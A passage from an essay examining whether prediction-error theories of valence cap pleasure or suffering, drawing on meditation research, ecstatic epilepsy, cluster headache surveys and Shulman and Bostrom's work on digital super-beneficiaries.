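This objection applies less to Hesp and colleagues' charge, because G includes the agent's preferences. But the charge depends only on differences in G between policies, so adding 100 to every G changes none of the probabilities or charges. Someone trapped by a flood, with only terrible options, would get the same positive charge from confirming which option was least terrible as someone choosing between two good restaurants would get from confirming which was better.

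### A good state or a bad one

In Hesp and colleagues' model, the agent uses the change in its confidence, called affective charge, to infer whether it is in a good or bad state. Valence is the inferred state, although Pattisapu and colleagues describe the model as defining valence as the change itself. The good state goes with high confidence and the bad state with low confidence, so the inference also sets how confidently the agent makes its next decision. In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) builds an account of desire on a similar hierarchy, in which an inference about affective charge guides the agent's confidence in particular plans.

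The agent gives the good state a probability between 0 and 1. No charge, however negative or positive, can push the probability outside this range, so momentary valence is limited in both directions. How far it can move in each direction again depends on the probability the agent starts with.

Net valence behaves differently here because the probability is a level and can stay high. Suppose an hour of certainty about the good state counts as +1 and an hour of certainty about the bad state as −1. A thousand good hours then give +1,000, and they don't require any earlier bad hours. Over a long enough life, neither pleasure nor suffering has a cap, and net valence no longer has one either.

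The answer again depends on the scale. Raising confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to 0.999 adds little probability, but each step adds more than 2 to the natural logarithm of the odds, which has no upper or lower limit. It isn't obvious that either number measures how good the agent feels, since a person can be certain of feeling only slightly better than neutral. A model with two states can't represent that. A modeller could add more states, from mild to intense, but would then have to decide how good the best one is and how bad the worst one is.

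## Pleasure that seems to need no prior deficit

Error-reduction accounts that cap net valence do so because, in them, pleasure has to remove error, bodily need or doubt. If some pleasures remove none of these, the cap doesn't apply to them.

Plato discussed such pleasures in the *Philebus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. Socrates first describes pleasure as restoration. Thirst disrupts the body's natural state and hurts, and drinking restores that state and feels good. He then distinguishes "pure" pleasures, which no pain precedes. These include beautiful colours and shapes, certain sounds, most smells, and learning. Someone who walks past a rose bush can enjoy the scent without having missed it.

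Socrates says that these pleasures do fill a lack, but that the lack is imperceptible and painless, while filling it can be felt. Defenders of error-reduction accounts can still reply that something was missing or badly predicted and the person didn't notice.

This reply preserves the idea that pleasure is relief, but it may undermine the cap on net valence. Suppose a lack of pleasant scents builds up by 4 units over ten hours, and smelling a rose removes it in four seconds. If the unnoticed buildup doesn't count as displeasure, the person gains a net 4 units a day, like the sleeper whose free energy climbs overnight. If it does count, the net is zero and the cap holds, but a defender then has to count displeasure that nobody notices, averaging about 0.0001 units per second, compared with 1 unit per second for the pleasure.

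Cabanac's fasting participants kept enjoying the smell of orange syrup for an hour, which suggests that smelling it wasn't filling a separate, hidden lack of smells. If it had been, the lack should have shrunk and their enjoyment should have faded.

### Saccharin and electric current

In the 1940s, many psychologists agreed with Clark Hull that a reward works by reducing a drive such as hunger. Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby tested this with saccharin in *Reward Value of a Non-Nutritive Sweet Taste* (1950). Hungry rats learned to choose the arm of a T-shaped maze that led to a saccharin solution, although drinking it did not reduce their hunger. The rats might have learned earlier in life that sweet things are nourishing, but that association should have weakened as they kept drinking saccharin and getting no nourishment from it.

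Rats drank more saccharin when hungry than when full, so need still mattered. The experiment is evidence against the view that reward is an actual fall in need, but it is compatible with Keramati and Gutkin's proposal that the brain mistakes sweetness for energy.

A reward with no taste at all is harder to explain. In *Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation of Septal Area and Other Regions of Rat Brain* (1954), James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in 15 rats and gave them a lever that delivered a brief current. The four rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region deep in the front half of the brain, spent 75–92% of their time responding while the current was available, and one pressed the lever more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. When the experimenters switched the current off, the rats soon stopped pressing.

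The current supplied neither food nor water, so it relieved no ordinary need. J. Anthony Deutsch later suggested that each pulse both rewards the animal and creates a drive for the next pulse, which would explain why the rats stopped pressing so quickly when the current was turned off. If each pulse adds 1 unit of drive and the next removes it, 7,500 presses give about 7,500 units of relief and about as many units of new need, so pleasure is still limited by the need that precedes it.

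But it isn't clear that the rats felt pleasure. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting", the motivation to get a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. He measures liking by facial reactions. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter liquids, much as human babies do. In *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward* (1998), Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats no longer sought food, but they reacted to sugar as positively as before. Conversely, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein had found in 1991 that electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus made rats eat but didn't make them react more positively to the taste of sugar.

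Lever pressing therefore shows that a rat wants the current, but not that it likes it. The saccharin experiment is somewhat better evidence about pleasure, because sweet tastes produce liking reactions. People can describe what they feel, so the most useful cases are human states of intense bliss that satisfy no obvious need.

### The dark room

A person can keep prediction error low by sitting still in a dark, silent room, where sensory input is almost perfectly predictable. If brains work to minimise prediction error, why do people ever leave? This is called the dark-room problem.

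The usual answer is that people have built-in expectations about their bodies. They expect to be fed, so hunger registers as an error and drives them to eat. Van de Cruys adds that people also have expectations about themselves. Someone who expects to be good at darts has to tolerate many bad throws while learning, so a good predictor always expects some surprises.

Scott Alexander credits a different answer to Andrés Gómez Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute in his Astral Codex Ten post *Jhanas and the Dark Room Problem*. Gómez Emilsson thinks that sitting in a dark room can be wonderful for someone who concentrates well enough. On this view, a metronome is dull only because it can't hold an ordinary listener's attention, while a symphony is less regular but complicated enough to stay interesting. A listener who could attend fully to the metronome would enjoy it more than the symphony,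 and would enjoy silence even more. The evidence is Gómez Emilsson's own experience and other meditators' reports.

This answer conflicts with the view that valence is the rate at which error falls. For example, suppose a person enters a dark room and their error drops from 10 to 0 in the first minute, stays at 0 for ten minutes, and climbs back to 10 in the minute they leave. To represent the view that low error itself feels good, let valence per minute be 10 minus the error, so that the person's ordinary state is neutral.

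| Valence is | Going in | Ten minutes inside | Coming out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the rate at which error falls | +10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| that rate compared with an accurate expectation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| low error itself | +5 | +100 | +5 | +110 |

On the rate view, a dark room is pleasant to enter and then neutral, so people have no reason to stay. That solves the dark-room problem, but it also means that nobody could feel lasting bliss there. If low error itself feels good, lasting bliss is easy to explain, but it is hard to explain why few people find well-practised habits ecstatic, since those habits also produce little error.

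The choice between these views also determines which kind of pleasure has a limit. If low error feels good, the limit applies to momentary pleasure instead of net valence. No minute in this example can be better than +10, but each further minute at zero error adds another 10, with no earlier suffering required. Suffering is still unlimited in the formula, since an error of 1,000 would give −990 per minute.

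In Qualia Computing's *On Dark Rooms, Jhanas, Ecstasy, and the Symmetry Theory of Valence*, Gómez Emilsson replies to a draft of the post and departs from both views. He agrees that a dark room at first causes large prediction errors, because people don't expect to be in one, and that it starts to feel great once they do. But he thinks pleasure comes from the regularity of the inner state, and that errors feel bad only because they usually disturb it by making the brain's activity less harmonious. He therefore predicts that the right drug could make someone feel wonderful while they were making many errors. He also proposes an experiment in which researchers create harmonious brain activity while suppressing the brain's pleasure centres, and then activate the pleasure centres while suppressing the harmony. On his theory, only the first condition should feel good. If he is right, a limit on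 error reduction does not imply a limit on pleasure.

### Jhana

The jhanas are eight states of absorption that Buddhist meditators enter in sequence by concentrating on a single object, such as the breath. *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation* (Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues, 2013) reports that meditators describe the first as intense physical pleasure, the second as joy throughout the body, the third as deep contentment and the fourth as profound peace. The other four are subtler, with names such as "infinite space" and "nothingness". In all eight, inner speech and awareness of the outside world fade.

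Hagerty and colleagues studied one man with about 6,000 hours of meditation practice. He compared the second jhana to "opening a birthday gift and getting exactly what you most wished for". Activity in his nucleus accumbens, a part of the reward system, rose steeply in that state, fell back in the third jhana and was below its resting level by the fifth. He moved his head too much in the first jhana for the scanner to record his brain activity. The scans couldn't separate the dopamine system from the opioid system, so on Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking, the activity could reflect either or both.

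For years most of the evidence came from case studies like this one. *Integrated Phenomenology and Brain Connectivity Demonstrate Changes in Nonlinear Processing* (2025) analyses 29 EEG sessions with a single meditator, and *Multimodal neurophenomenology of advanced concentration absorption meditation* (2025) combines EEG and brain scans, also from one person. *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness* (Yang, Potash and colleagues, 2025) reports the first group study with a high-resolution 7-tesla scanner, using 20 participants who averaged about 20,500 hours of practice. As they moved through the jhanas, local activity decreased in frontal regions and in parts of the brainstem linked to arousal, and increased in regions at the back of the brain that handle vision and the body.

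These results show that the jhanas differ from ordinary thinking, but they don't measure prediction error. They also provide little evidence about how long bliss lasts, because participants rated bliss only for the first two jhanas. They rated contentment for the third, equanimity for the fourth and formlessness for the rest.

### Why lasting bliss is a problem for the rate view

Yang and colleagues' participants took 33.6 minutes on average to go through all eight jhanas, or about four minutes for each. Suppose the first two gave a steady valence of 1 unit per second. On the rate view, error would have to fall by about 500 units over those eight minutes, compared with only 20 units for twenty seconds of equally intense bliss. To sustain the bliss, error would have to keep falling at the same fast rate for as long as it lasted.

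Error also tends to fall more slowly as less of it remains. If half the remaining error disappeared every minute, bliss after eight minutes would be 1/256 as strong as at the start. Yet according to Hagerty and colleagues, meditators say they can maintain great happiness for long periods.

One reply is that predictions can keep getting sharper. *The Spiral of Attention, Arousal, and Release* draws on Joffily and Coricelli and on Hesp and colleagues to explain how concentration could reinforce itself. Closer attention gives the object more precision, so the meditator perceives it more clearly and grows more confident, which feels good and attracts further attention. In a continuous model surprisal has no fixed minimum, so valence could stay positive for as long as this cycle continued. But each nat of improvement requires both the remaining error and its expected spread to shrink by a factor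 of about 2.7. At half a nat per minute, eight minutes of bliss would require them to shrink about 55-fold, which is conceivable. An hour would require a factor of about ten trillion, which is beyond the precision of any sense organ.

Hagerty and colleagues suggest another mechanism, in which the meditator treats each moment of the breath as a tiny task and gets a small reward for completing it. The rewards could continue for as long as the breathing did. But if each task raises error by 1 unit before removing it, a hundred tasks give 100 units of displeasure and 100 of pleasure. If the two blend because they alternate too quickly to be felt separately, the result is neutral. This mechanism produces lasting bliss only if setting a task doesn't count as a rise in error, as it doesn't for the robot that starts a new record for each goal.

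A defender could also say that jhana relieves a burden so constant that people don't notice it, such as planning, worrying and keeping track of oneself. The decrease in frontal and brainstem activity is consistent with this. But the relief comes when the burden is lifted, so it explains the joy of entering jhana better than the joy of staying there. The idea can be tested because a larger burden should bring more relief. The same meditator should feel more bliss after a stressful day than after a quiet week on retreat, even if they reach the same final state. If low error itself feels good, the bliss should be the same in both cases.

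The effects of practice are harder to explain if jhana feels good because error falls faster than expected. An expert knows what is coming and should therefore feel little pleasure. But according to Hagerty and colleagues, meditators report reaching the same state faster and with less effort over the years, the opposite of the tolerance that drug users develop.

The end of jhana is also a problem for the rate view. If error returns to its usual level, leaving jhana should bring as much displeasure in total as entering it brought pleasure. But Yang and colleagues' participants finished in a state the researchers call "afterglow", and Hagerty and colleagues mention no reports of withdrawal symptoms. A defender could answer that error returns slowly. If jhana removed 500 units of error and they came back over ten hours, the displeasure would average only 0.014 units per second. An experimenter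 could look for it by asking meditators to rate their mood for the rest of the day.

The order of the jhanas is the best support for the rate view. Joy comes early and peace follows, as should happen if error falls quickly at first and then settles at a low level. Reward-system activity in Hagerty and colleagues' meditator followed the same course. If low error itself felt good, the later jhanas should be the most blissful, provided that error is lowest there. But meditators rank even the later jhanas as happier than ordinary rest, which counts against the pure rate view because a steady state should then feel neutral.

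### Measuring error during meditation

Researchers often measure the brain's response to error by playing a series of identical tones with an occasional different one. The odd tone produces an electrical response called mismatch negativity. *What Do Mismatch Negativity (MMN) Responses Tell Us About Tinnitus?* explains that this response depends on both the size of the error and the precision of the prediction. It also grows with attention and partly reflects the brain's adaptation to repeated sounds, so it isn't a pure measure of error.

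Results from meditators conflict. *Neurophysiological mechanisms of focused attention meditation*, a review, describes mixed findings, including one study in which the response was larger during meditation than at rest. PsyPost's *Neuroimaging study shows traditional Buddhist meditation tunes out external distractions* reports a smaller response in experienced monks. *Meditation and complexity* reports that brain activity tends to be more complex during meditation than during rest or mind-wandering. This is evidence against the idea that meditation simply quiets the brain, and it fits the proposal that prediction errors travel further up the brain's hierarchy during meditation. Most of this research concerns other kinds of meditation, but it means we can't assume that blissful meditators have low prediction error.

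The tones could still help separate the theories if experimenters played them throughout a long jhana. On the rate view, bliss should be strongest while the response to odd tones is shrinking and fade once it levels off. If low error feels good, bliss should last as long as the response stays small. Bliss that followed neither pattern would favour a theory like Gómez Emilsson's. The experimenters would also need to measure prediction errors about the body, since a meditator who ignores sounds may still be predicting their breath.

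The EEG study *The Human Default Consciousness and Its Disruption* recorded striking rhythms in meditators, some of which resembled seizures. Gómez Emilsson cites it as showing a very tight match between the jhanas and smoothly repeating brain activity. But an earlier pilot had found no clear EEG signature for each jhana, and the researchers chose not to rely on the meditators' own judgments of which jhana they were in. The recordings therefore can't show that particular rhythms go with particular degrees of bliss.

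### Ecstatic seizures

Some people feel bliss during a seizure. In *Ecstatic or Mystical Experience through Epilepsy* (2023), the neurologist Fabienne Picard describes a rare form of epilepsy in which seizures begin with physical well-being, mental clarity and sometimes a feeling of unity with everything. This opening phase, the aura, usually lasts from a few seconds to half a minute, and always less than two or three minutes. A 2016 review counted 52 published cases. Picard has since identified about 30 patients, and thinks many more keep quiet for fear of seeming mentally ill. Some patients hesitate to take medication because they want the sensations, according to *Ecstatic and gelastic seizures related to the hypothalamus*.

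In detailed interviews, patients told Picard that they first felt certain, as everything seemed self-evident and coherent, and that bliss followed from this certainty. This order suggests that the bliss depends on something like the absence of error.

The evidence about where the feeling arises comes from patients who had electrodes in their brains before surgery. *Ecstatic Epileptic Seizures* describes the first, a 23-year-old woman who had had blissful seizures since she was 12. Stimulating the front upper part of her right insula, a fold of cortex that processes signals from the body, produced a pleasant floating sensation identical to her usual auras. Stimulating her amygdala produced anxiety. *Epilepsy and Ecstatic Experiences* (Picard, Bossaerts and Bartolomei, 2021) reports similar results in two more patients, with currents lasting three to five seconds.

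These patients' seizures might have altered their brains over the years, so it matters whether stimulation also works in people who never had ecstatic seizures. Picard, Mulatti and colleagues describe three such patients, in addition to two earlier ones, in *Induction of ecstatic phenomena via insular direct electrical stimulation*. One compared the feeling to being with her daughter in a meadow full of flowers on a sunny day. But according to Picard, stimulating this region produced no ecstatic experience in many other patients.

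### Blocked errors

Picard's main hypothesis is that the seizure prevents the anterior insula from generating prediction errors about the body. The body still differs from the brain's predictions as much as before, but the brain doesn't register the mismatch, so the person feels as if they had predicted everything perfectly. Picard and colleagues suggest that stimulation does the same by making neurons fire in synchrony, so they can't represent the difference between a prediction and a signal.

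Both the rate view and the low-error view can use this hypothesis. The rate view can explain a burst of bliss by the sudden fall in registered error when the errors stop registering, and the burst can be brief because an aura is so short. If low error itself feels good, the bliss comes from the absence of error and should last as long as the block does.

Picard's alternative hypothesis gives defenders a third option, in which the anterior insula predicts how large errors will be and signals surprise only when they are larger than predicted. A seizure blocks this signal, which also stops the rest of the brain from updating its predictions. Suppose valence is expected error minus registered error. A brain that expects 5 units of error and registers none then has a valence of +5 at every moment, and the bliss doesn't wear off because the expectation never adjusts. This would explain why a patient's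 auras stay much the same from one seizure to the next. But valence would then depend on the level of error relative to the expected level, so it could add up without limit for as long as the signal stayed blocked.

Neither hypothesis has direct support yet, because the stimulation studies recorded feelings and brain activity but not prediction errors. Reduced insula activity also doesn't guarantee bliss. *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation* found it in meditators who had deliberately suspended consciousness, and interprets it as a weaker link between experience and feelings of any kind. Losing the boundaries of the self doesn't always feel good either. In *Losing Ourselves*, Deane, Miller and Wilkinson (2020) compare the peace that meditators can find in selflessness with depersonalisation, a condition in which people feel painfully detached from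 themselves. They suggest that depersonalisation arises when the brain infers that it has lost control over the body's future. Picard thinks that ecstatic patients feel in control, so their bliss may depend on that feeling rather than on low error itself.

Researchers could first test whether prediction errors stop during blissful stimulation. Picard cites a brain-scanning study in which unexpected changes in breathing resistance produced error signals in the anterior insula. If doctors made the same changes while stimulating a patient and the usual error signal still appeared nearby, that would be evidence against the main hypothesis.

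If the signal disappeared, the timing of the bliss could distinguish between the remaining views. Suppose the current blocks errors within one second and stays on for five. On the rate view, the patient should feel a burst of bliss in the first second, nothing for the next four, and an equally intense burst of displeasure when the current stops and errors return. Picard mentions no such crash in these patients. If low error itself feels good, the bliss should last for all five seconds and then end. Feelings may take a few seconds to build and fade, so the experimenter would have to compare several durations and ask the patient to rate the feeling continuously. If the bliss lasted as long as the current, pleasure would depend on how long error stayed low, and a being that could stay in that state indefinitely would have no limit on its total pleasure.

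## Severe pain and whether suffering has a ceiling

The bliss of an ecstatic seizure lasts a few minutes at most. Cluster headache, a rare disorder, causes attacks of severe pain around one eye that last 15 minutes to three hours. The attacks can come up to eight times a day, often for weeks at a time. *Non-Invasive Vagus Nerve Stimulation in Cluster Headache*, a 2025 clinical guideline, reports that they lead 55% of patients to consider suicide. Pain this severe is a natural place to look for evidence that human suffering has no ceiling.

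### Ratings at the top of the scale

Burish and colleagues (2021), in *Cluster headache is one of the most intensely painful human conditions*, surveyed 1,604 patients online. The patients rated their attacks from 0 to 10, then rated any other painful conditions they had experienced from a list.

| Condition | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster headache | 9.7 | 0.6 |
| Childbirth | 7.2 | 2.0 |
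| Pancreatitis | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Kidney stones | 6.9 | 1.9 |

Everyone who rated childbirth or kidney stones had also had cluster headaches. This matters because, according to *The Measurement of Pleasure and Pain*, older rating methods don't allow valid comparisons between people. Someone whose worst pain was a broken toe may mean something different by a rating of 7 than someone who has had cluster headaches.

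The patients were rating from memory, though. Snoer, Lund and colleagues (2019), in *More precise phenotyping of cluster headache using prospective attack reports*, interviewed 57 patients about their usual attacks and then had them keep diaries, which covered 500 attacks. These patients remembered untreated attacks as longer and more severe than the ones they recorded. Memory may exaggerate other pains too, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the figure of 9.7.

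About 72% of Burish and colleagues' patients chose 10, and the rest averaged about 8.9. But a scale that stops at 10 can't show whether pain has a maximum. If three patients had attacks with true intensities of 100, 300 and 1,000 units, all three would choose 10 because the scale goes no higher. They would also all choose 10 if each attack reached exactly 100 units because the nervous system couldn't produce anything worse.

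Patients who chose 10 were more likely than the others to have swollen eyelids (77% against 66%) and a sweating face (60% against 49%), so the higher rating probably reflects a real difference in the attacks. Comparing symptoms among the patients who chose 10 might show whether their pain varied too, but they would first have to rate it on a longer scale.

### How error signals saturate

A signal saturates when it stops changing even as the thing it measures increases. Neurons saturate because each one needs a brief recovery period after firing. If that period is 2 milliseconds, the neuron can't fire more than 500 times a second, however large the error. A brain can respond to a larger error with more neurons, but it has a finite number. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, accept that saturation may limit experience, but point out that it doesn't show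 where the limit is.

Receptors impose another limit. A nerve ending that detects a chemical from damaged tissue has a finite number of receptors for it. Once the chemical occupies them all, releasing more can't strengthen the signal. So although Balduzzi's formula goes to minus infinity at death, the signals that reach the brain stay finite.

In a computer, the number format limits how large a stored error can be, whether or not the agent's model has a ceiling on surprisal. The 16-bit format common in machine learning can't store a finite number above 65,504, and above 32,768 it stores only multiples of 32. If the stored error is 40,000, adding 10 to it 960 times leaves it at 40,000, because each sum is rounded back to 40,000, while adding 9,600 at once gives 49,600. If suffering is a rise in stored error, the agent suffers only when the error is added all at once. A programmer could remove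 this difference by choosing a larger format, which would also raise the ceiling.

The view that valence is the rate at which error falls has a problem if the error signal can saturate. Suppose the signal in a cluster headache reaches its maximum after ten minutes and stays there for two hours. The patient should suffer for ten minutes and then feel neutral, but patients don't describe their attacks that way. A defender could say that the signal keeps rising for the whole two hours. But if the attack then fades in ten minutes, the error has to fall twelve times as fast as it rose, so the relief should be twelve times as intense as the pain.

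If high error itself feels bad, an error signal that stays at its maximum for two hours produces the worst pain it can for that whole time. Saturation then limits how bad any moment can be, but total suffering keeps growing until the attack ends.

### From error to felt intensity

The brain might also compress the error when turning it into a feeling. In three made-up conversions, an error E produces an intensity of E (linear), ln(1 + E) (logarithmic) or 10E/(E + 10) (saturating).

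| Error | Linear | Logarithmic | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.40 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.62 | 9.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 9.9999 |

Suffering is unbounded under the linear and logarithmic conversions, but its intensity stays below 10 under the saturating one. The logarithmic conversion needs an error of about 3 × 10⁴³ to produce an intensity of 100, so in practice it would limit suffering almost as much as a ceiling would. As error grows from 1 to 100, the logarithmic and saturating conversions both flatten out, so rough ratings from that range couldn't show which one has a ceiling.

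If valence is the change in converted error, the conversion also determines whether net valence is asymmetric. An agent that starts with an error of 10 can gain at most 10 under the linear conversion and 2.40 under the logarithmic one, but its losses have no limit under either. Under the saturating conversion, it can gain or lose at most 5.

The brain might instead convert each rise and fall separately, in which case rises and falls with equal totals may not cancel. Suppose error rises by 100 in one step, then returns to where it started in ten falls of 10. On the logarithmic conversion, the rise contributes −4.62 and the falls contribute +24.0, for a net of +19.4. Ten small rises followed by one large fall would give −19.4. Repeating the first pattern would push net valence up without limit, and repeating the second would push it down without limit.

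Weber's law provides some evidence about the shape of the conversion. It holds that people notice proportional differences, so someone who can't tell 100 grams from 105 can't tell 200 from 210 either. In *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, Gómez-Emilsson (2019) describes two explanations. The senses may compress strong stimuli before people feel them, so that the feeling is compressed too. Or the feeling may keep growing while people get worse at detecting differences within it. Gómez-Emilsson favours the second explanation for pleasure and pain, which would mean that ratings understate the most extreme experiences.

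He cites the inventors of pain scales. The entomologist Justin Schmidt, who let more than 80 species of insect sting him, rated the stings from 1 to 4 and said that each point was about ten times as painful as the one below. On a scale that cluster headache patients use, a 10 is ten times as intense as a 5, so each point multiplies the pain by about 1.6. These ratings are the impressions of people with unusual experience of pain, and they are evidence that pain varies widely in intensity. But both scales have a maximum rating, and neither shows whether pain can go beyond it.

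### Comparing the best with the worst

Gómez-Emilsson also ran a survey on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. After he removed 13 probable bots, 97 people remained. They described their three most pleasurable and three most painful experiences. For both pleasure and pain, they estimated how many times more intense the top experience was than the second. Falling in love and the birth of children were the most common pleasures, and a father's death was the most common pain.

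In Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's later analysis of 77 usable answers for each kind of experience, the median ratio was 2 for both pleasure and pain. They argue that a range of 100 to 1 between the strongest and mildest experiences would need only six or seven such doublings. That assumes the doubling continues down to the mildest experiences, but the question covered only the top of the range. For 86% of respondents on pain and 88% on pleasure, ratings from 0 to 10 implied a smaller ratio than the one they gave directly, so people seem to squeeze extreme experiences of both kinds into the top of the scale.

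The survey results don't suggest that pain has a longer tail than pleasure, but the survey couldn't easily have detected one. Someone whose two worst pains were 100 and 50 and whose two best pleasures were 10 and 5 would report a ratio of 2 for both. The survey also didn't specify whether an experience should last a minute or a month, or be physical or emotional, and Gómez-Emilsson admits that it lacked rigour. The respondents had "Masters" status, which the website gives to people with a good record of completed tasks, but the later paper describes this as a "master's qualification" and calls them highly educated.

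In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) had 474 Americans weigh happiness against suffering. One group imagined a world where some people always feel as if they are falling in love and the rest always feel as if they are being tortured. On average, they said about 75% of people would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing. The other group imagined a world where everyone spends part of their life in each state, and said people would have to be happy about 75% of the time. But participants may simply have thought that torture is more intense than love, as Caviola and colleagues acknowledge.

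In their next study, with 356 people, they tried to match the intensities of happiness and suffering by using a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable. The last column below is an illustrative calculation, based on the average answers, of how many points of happiness one point of suffering would have to cancel for the world's happiness and suffering to balance.

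| Happy people are at | Unhappy people are at | Share who must be happy | Implied weight of suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | −100 | 72% | 2.6 |
| +1 | −1 | 65% | 1.8 |
| +1 | −100 | 82% | 0.05 |
| +100 | −1 | 62% | about 160 |

No single weight fits these answers. Someone who took the scale literally and counted suffering and happiness equally would need only 1% of people to be at +100 if the others were at −1, but participants wanted 62%. Participants seem to have barely adjusted for the hundredfold difference in intensity, so the 72% is weak evidence about how suffering compares with happiness. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, also notes that framing effects are hard to avoid in such surveys and that some results seem contradictory.

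Caviola and colleagues also describe a pilot study by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, with only 14 participants. Pressing a button would give one person a minute of intense pain, and would give similarly intense pleasure either to another person for ten minutes or to ten people for one minute. Nobody would press it. When participants could ask for more minutes of pleasure, the fewest anyone accepted was 800. When they could ask for more people, all but one said no number would be enough.

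These answers may reflect moral views rather than judgments about intensity. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering distinguishes the claim that extreme suffering is inherently stronger than extreme happiness from the claim that preventing it has moral priority. Someone who thinks the pain and the pleasure are equally intense could still refuse to press the button because doing so would hurt one person to benefit another.

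### What "stronger" means

*Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001) reviews the broadest evidence that bad outweighs good, covering relationships, learning, memory and many other areas. The paper defines strength as causal impact, so a bad event is stronger than a good one if its effects are larger, more consistent, more varied or longer lasting. A bad event can therefore be stronger even if it feels no more intense at its worst than a good event feels at its best.

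In one of the reviewed studies, lottery winners were no happier than other people about a year later, while people paralysed in an accident were still less happy. In another, a bad day lowered people's well-being the next day, but a good day had no noticeable effect on the next. Both findings are about how long an effect lasts. In a third, good events raised good mood about as much as bad events raised bad mood, but bad events also lowered good mood. The bad events therefore affected both kinds of mood, without a clear difference in intensity.

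Some findings do concern intensity. For example, people expect to be more upset about losing $50 than happy about gaining it. But this loss is small and imagined, so the finding is weak evidence about how the worst pain compares with the greatest pleasure.

Attention and motivation are separate matters. A mild toothache can hold someone's attention all afternoon, while an equally mild pleasure goes unnoticed, and evolution may have favoured people who attended to danger first. Pain can also make people desperate to escape it, as the suicidal thoughts of cluster headache patients show. Yet extreme pleasure can also be a strong motivator. Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, wrote of a character who would give ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss before a seizure. If the bliss lasted five seconds, each second would be worth about 63 million seconds of ordinary life, so such statements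 shouldn't be read as measurements.

Baumeister and colleagues think that many good events can outweigh one bad one, so frequency can favour pleasure even if bad events are stronger. In the British Psychological Society's *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, one of them says that bad is stronger than good when all else is equal, and reports that no genuine exception has turned up since 2001. But their review began with about 100 replies to an email to psychologists and was not a systematic search. They also accept that nobody can objectively match a lottery win with paralysis.

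### Larger than pleasure, or without limit

If the worst pain a person can feel had an intensity of 300 and the greatest pleasure an intensity of 100, suffering could get much more intense than pleasure but would still have a ceiling. Pleasure and suffering could also both be unbounded, yet equally intense in everything people have experienced so far. So the claim that suffering is much more intense than pleasure and the claim that it is unbounded don't imply each other.

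The surveys and the review give fairly good evidence that bad events affect people for longer and more widely than good ones, but only weak evidence that the worst suffering is more intense than the greatest pleasure. They can't show that suffering is unbounded, because every reported pain is finite. A report of worse pain would show only that the ceiling, if there is one, is higher than people had thought.

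Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose a thought experiment to measure the full range of pain. An experimenter starts from a neutral state, increases the pain by the smallest amount the person can notice, and counts the steps until the person passes out or stops noticing any difference. In a human, the count would eventually end. Limits on firing rates and receptors also suggest that any particular brain has a ceiling, though nobody knows how high it is. A being with more neurons or a larger number format could have a higher one.

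## Digital minds with a greater capacity for happiness

A larger brain or computer could raise the limit on pleasure as well as on suffering. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that engineers could eventually build super-beneficiaries, digital minds that get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. Such a mind resembles the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being that gains more from every sacrifice than others lose by making it, so a utilitarian would apparently have to give it everything.

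Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes by which a digital mind could become a super-beneficiary. If valence is the rate at which error falls, net valence over a life can't exceed the starting error, but this cap affects only some of the routes.

| Route | What it would involve | Effect of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | Copying minds as fast as hardware allows | None, since each copy has its own cap |
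| Cost of living | Minds that need no food, housing or medicine | More lives are affordable, but longer ones add nothing |
| Subjective speed | Thousands of subjective years in one calendar year | More pleasure and displeasure, same net limit |
| Hedonic skew | More time in pleasant states, less in painful ones | Rules out a lasting improvement |
| Hedonic range | Bliss that no human brain could produce | Allows it, but net valence stays capped |
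| Inexpensive preferences | Wishes that are very easy to satisfy | None |
| Preference strength | Wishes stronger than any human's | None |
| Objective goods | More knowledge, achievement, friendship or virtue | None |
| Mind scale | Minds of whatever size is most efficient | The cap grows with the starting error |

The cap concerns feelings, so it doesn't limit well-being if well-being consists in getting what one wants. One of Shulman and Bostrom's examples is a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, a desire that is already satisfied whatever the mind feels.

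*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the list mixes two claims. Faster copying makes digital minds more numerous, but doesn't make any one of them better at turning resources into well-being. The difference matters because the limit on net valence applies to each life separately. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one human needs for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 times as much life, but on the rate view the ten minds have only ten starting errors to remove, so their combined limit is ten times that of one mind.

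### A better balance or a wider range

The cap on pleasure affects hedonic skew and hedonic range very differently. A mind with a better hedonic skew has the same range of feelings as a human but spends more of its time in the good ones. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could achieve this by loosening the limits on pleasure that served reproduction in humans. Hunger regulates the pleasure of food, libido regulates the pleasure of sex, and boredom and tolerance wear down most repeated pleasures.

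On the rate view, a designer can't build a mind that enjoys food without hunger or whose pleasure lasts in a steady state. Without hunger there is no error to remove, and a steady state is neutral by definition. Shulman and Bostrom treat hunger and boredom as restrictions on pleasure, but a defender of the rate view treats them as consequences of what pleasure is.

A mind with a wider hedonic range could feel more intense bliss or misery than any human. Shulman and Bostrom call this possibility more speculative than a better balance of pleasure to suffering, but it is the one the rate view allows, because a mind could start with more prediction error and reduce it faster.

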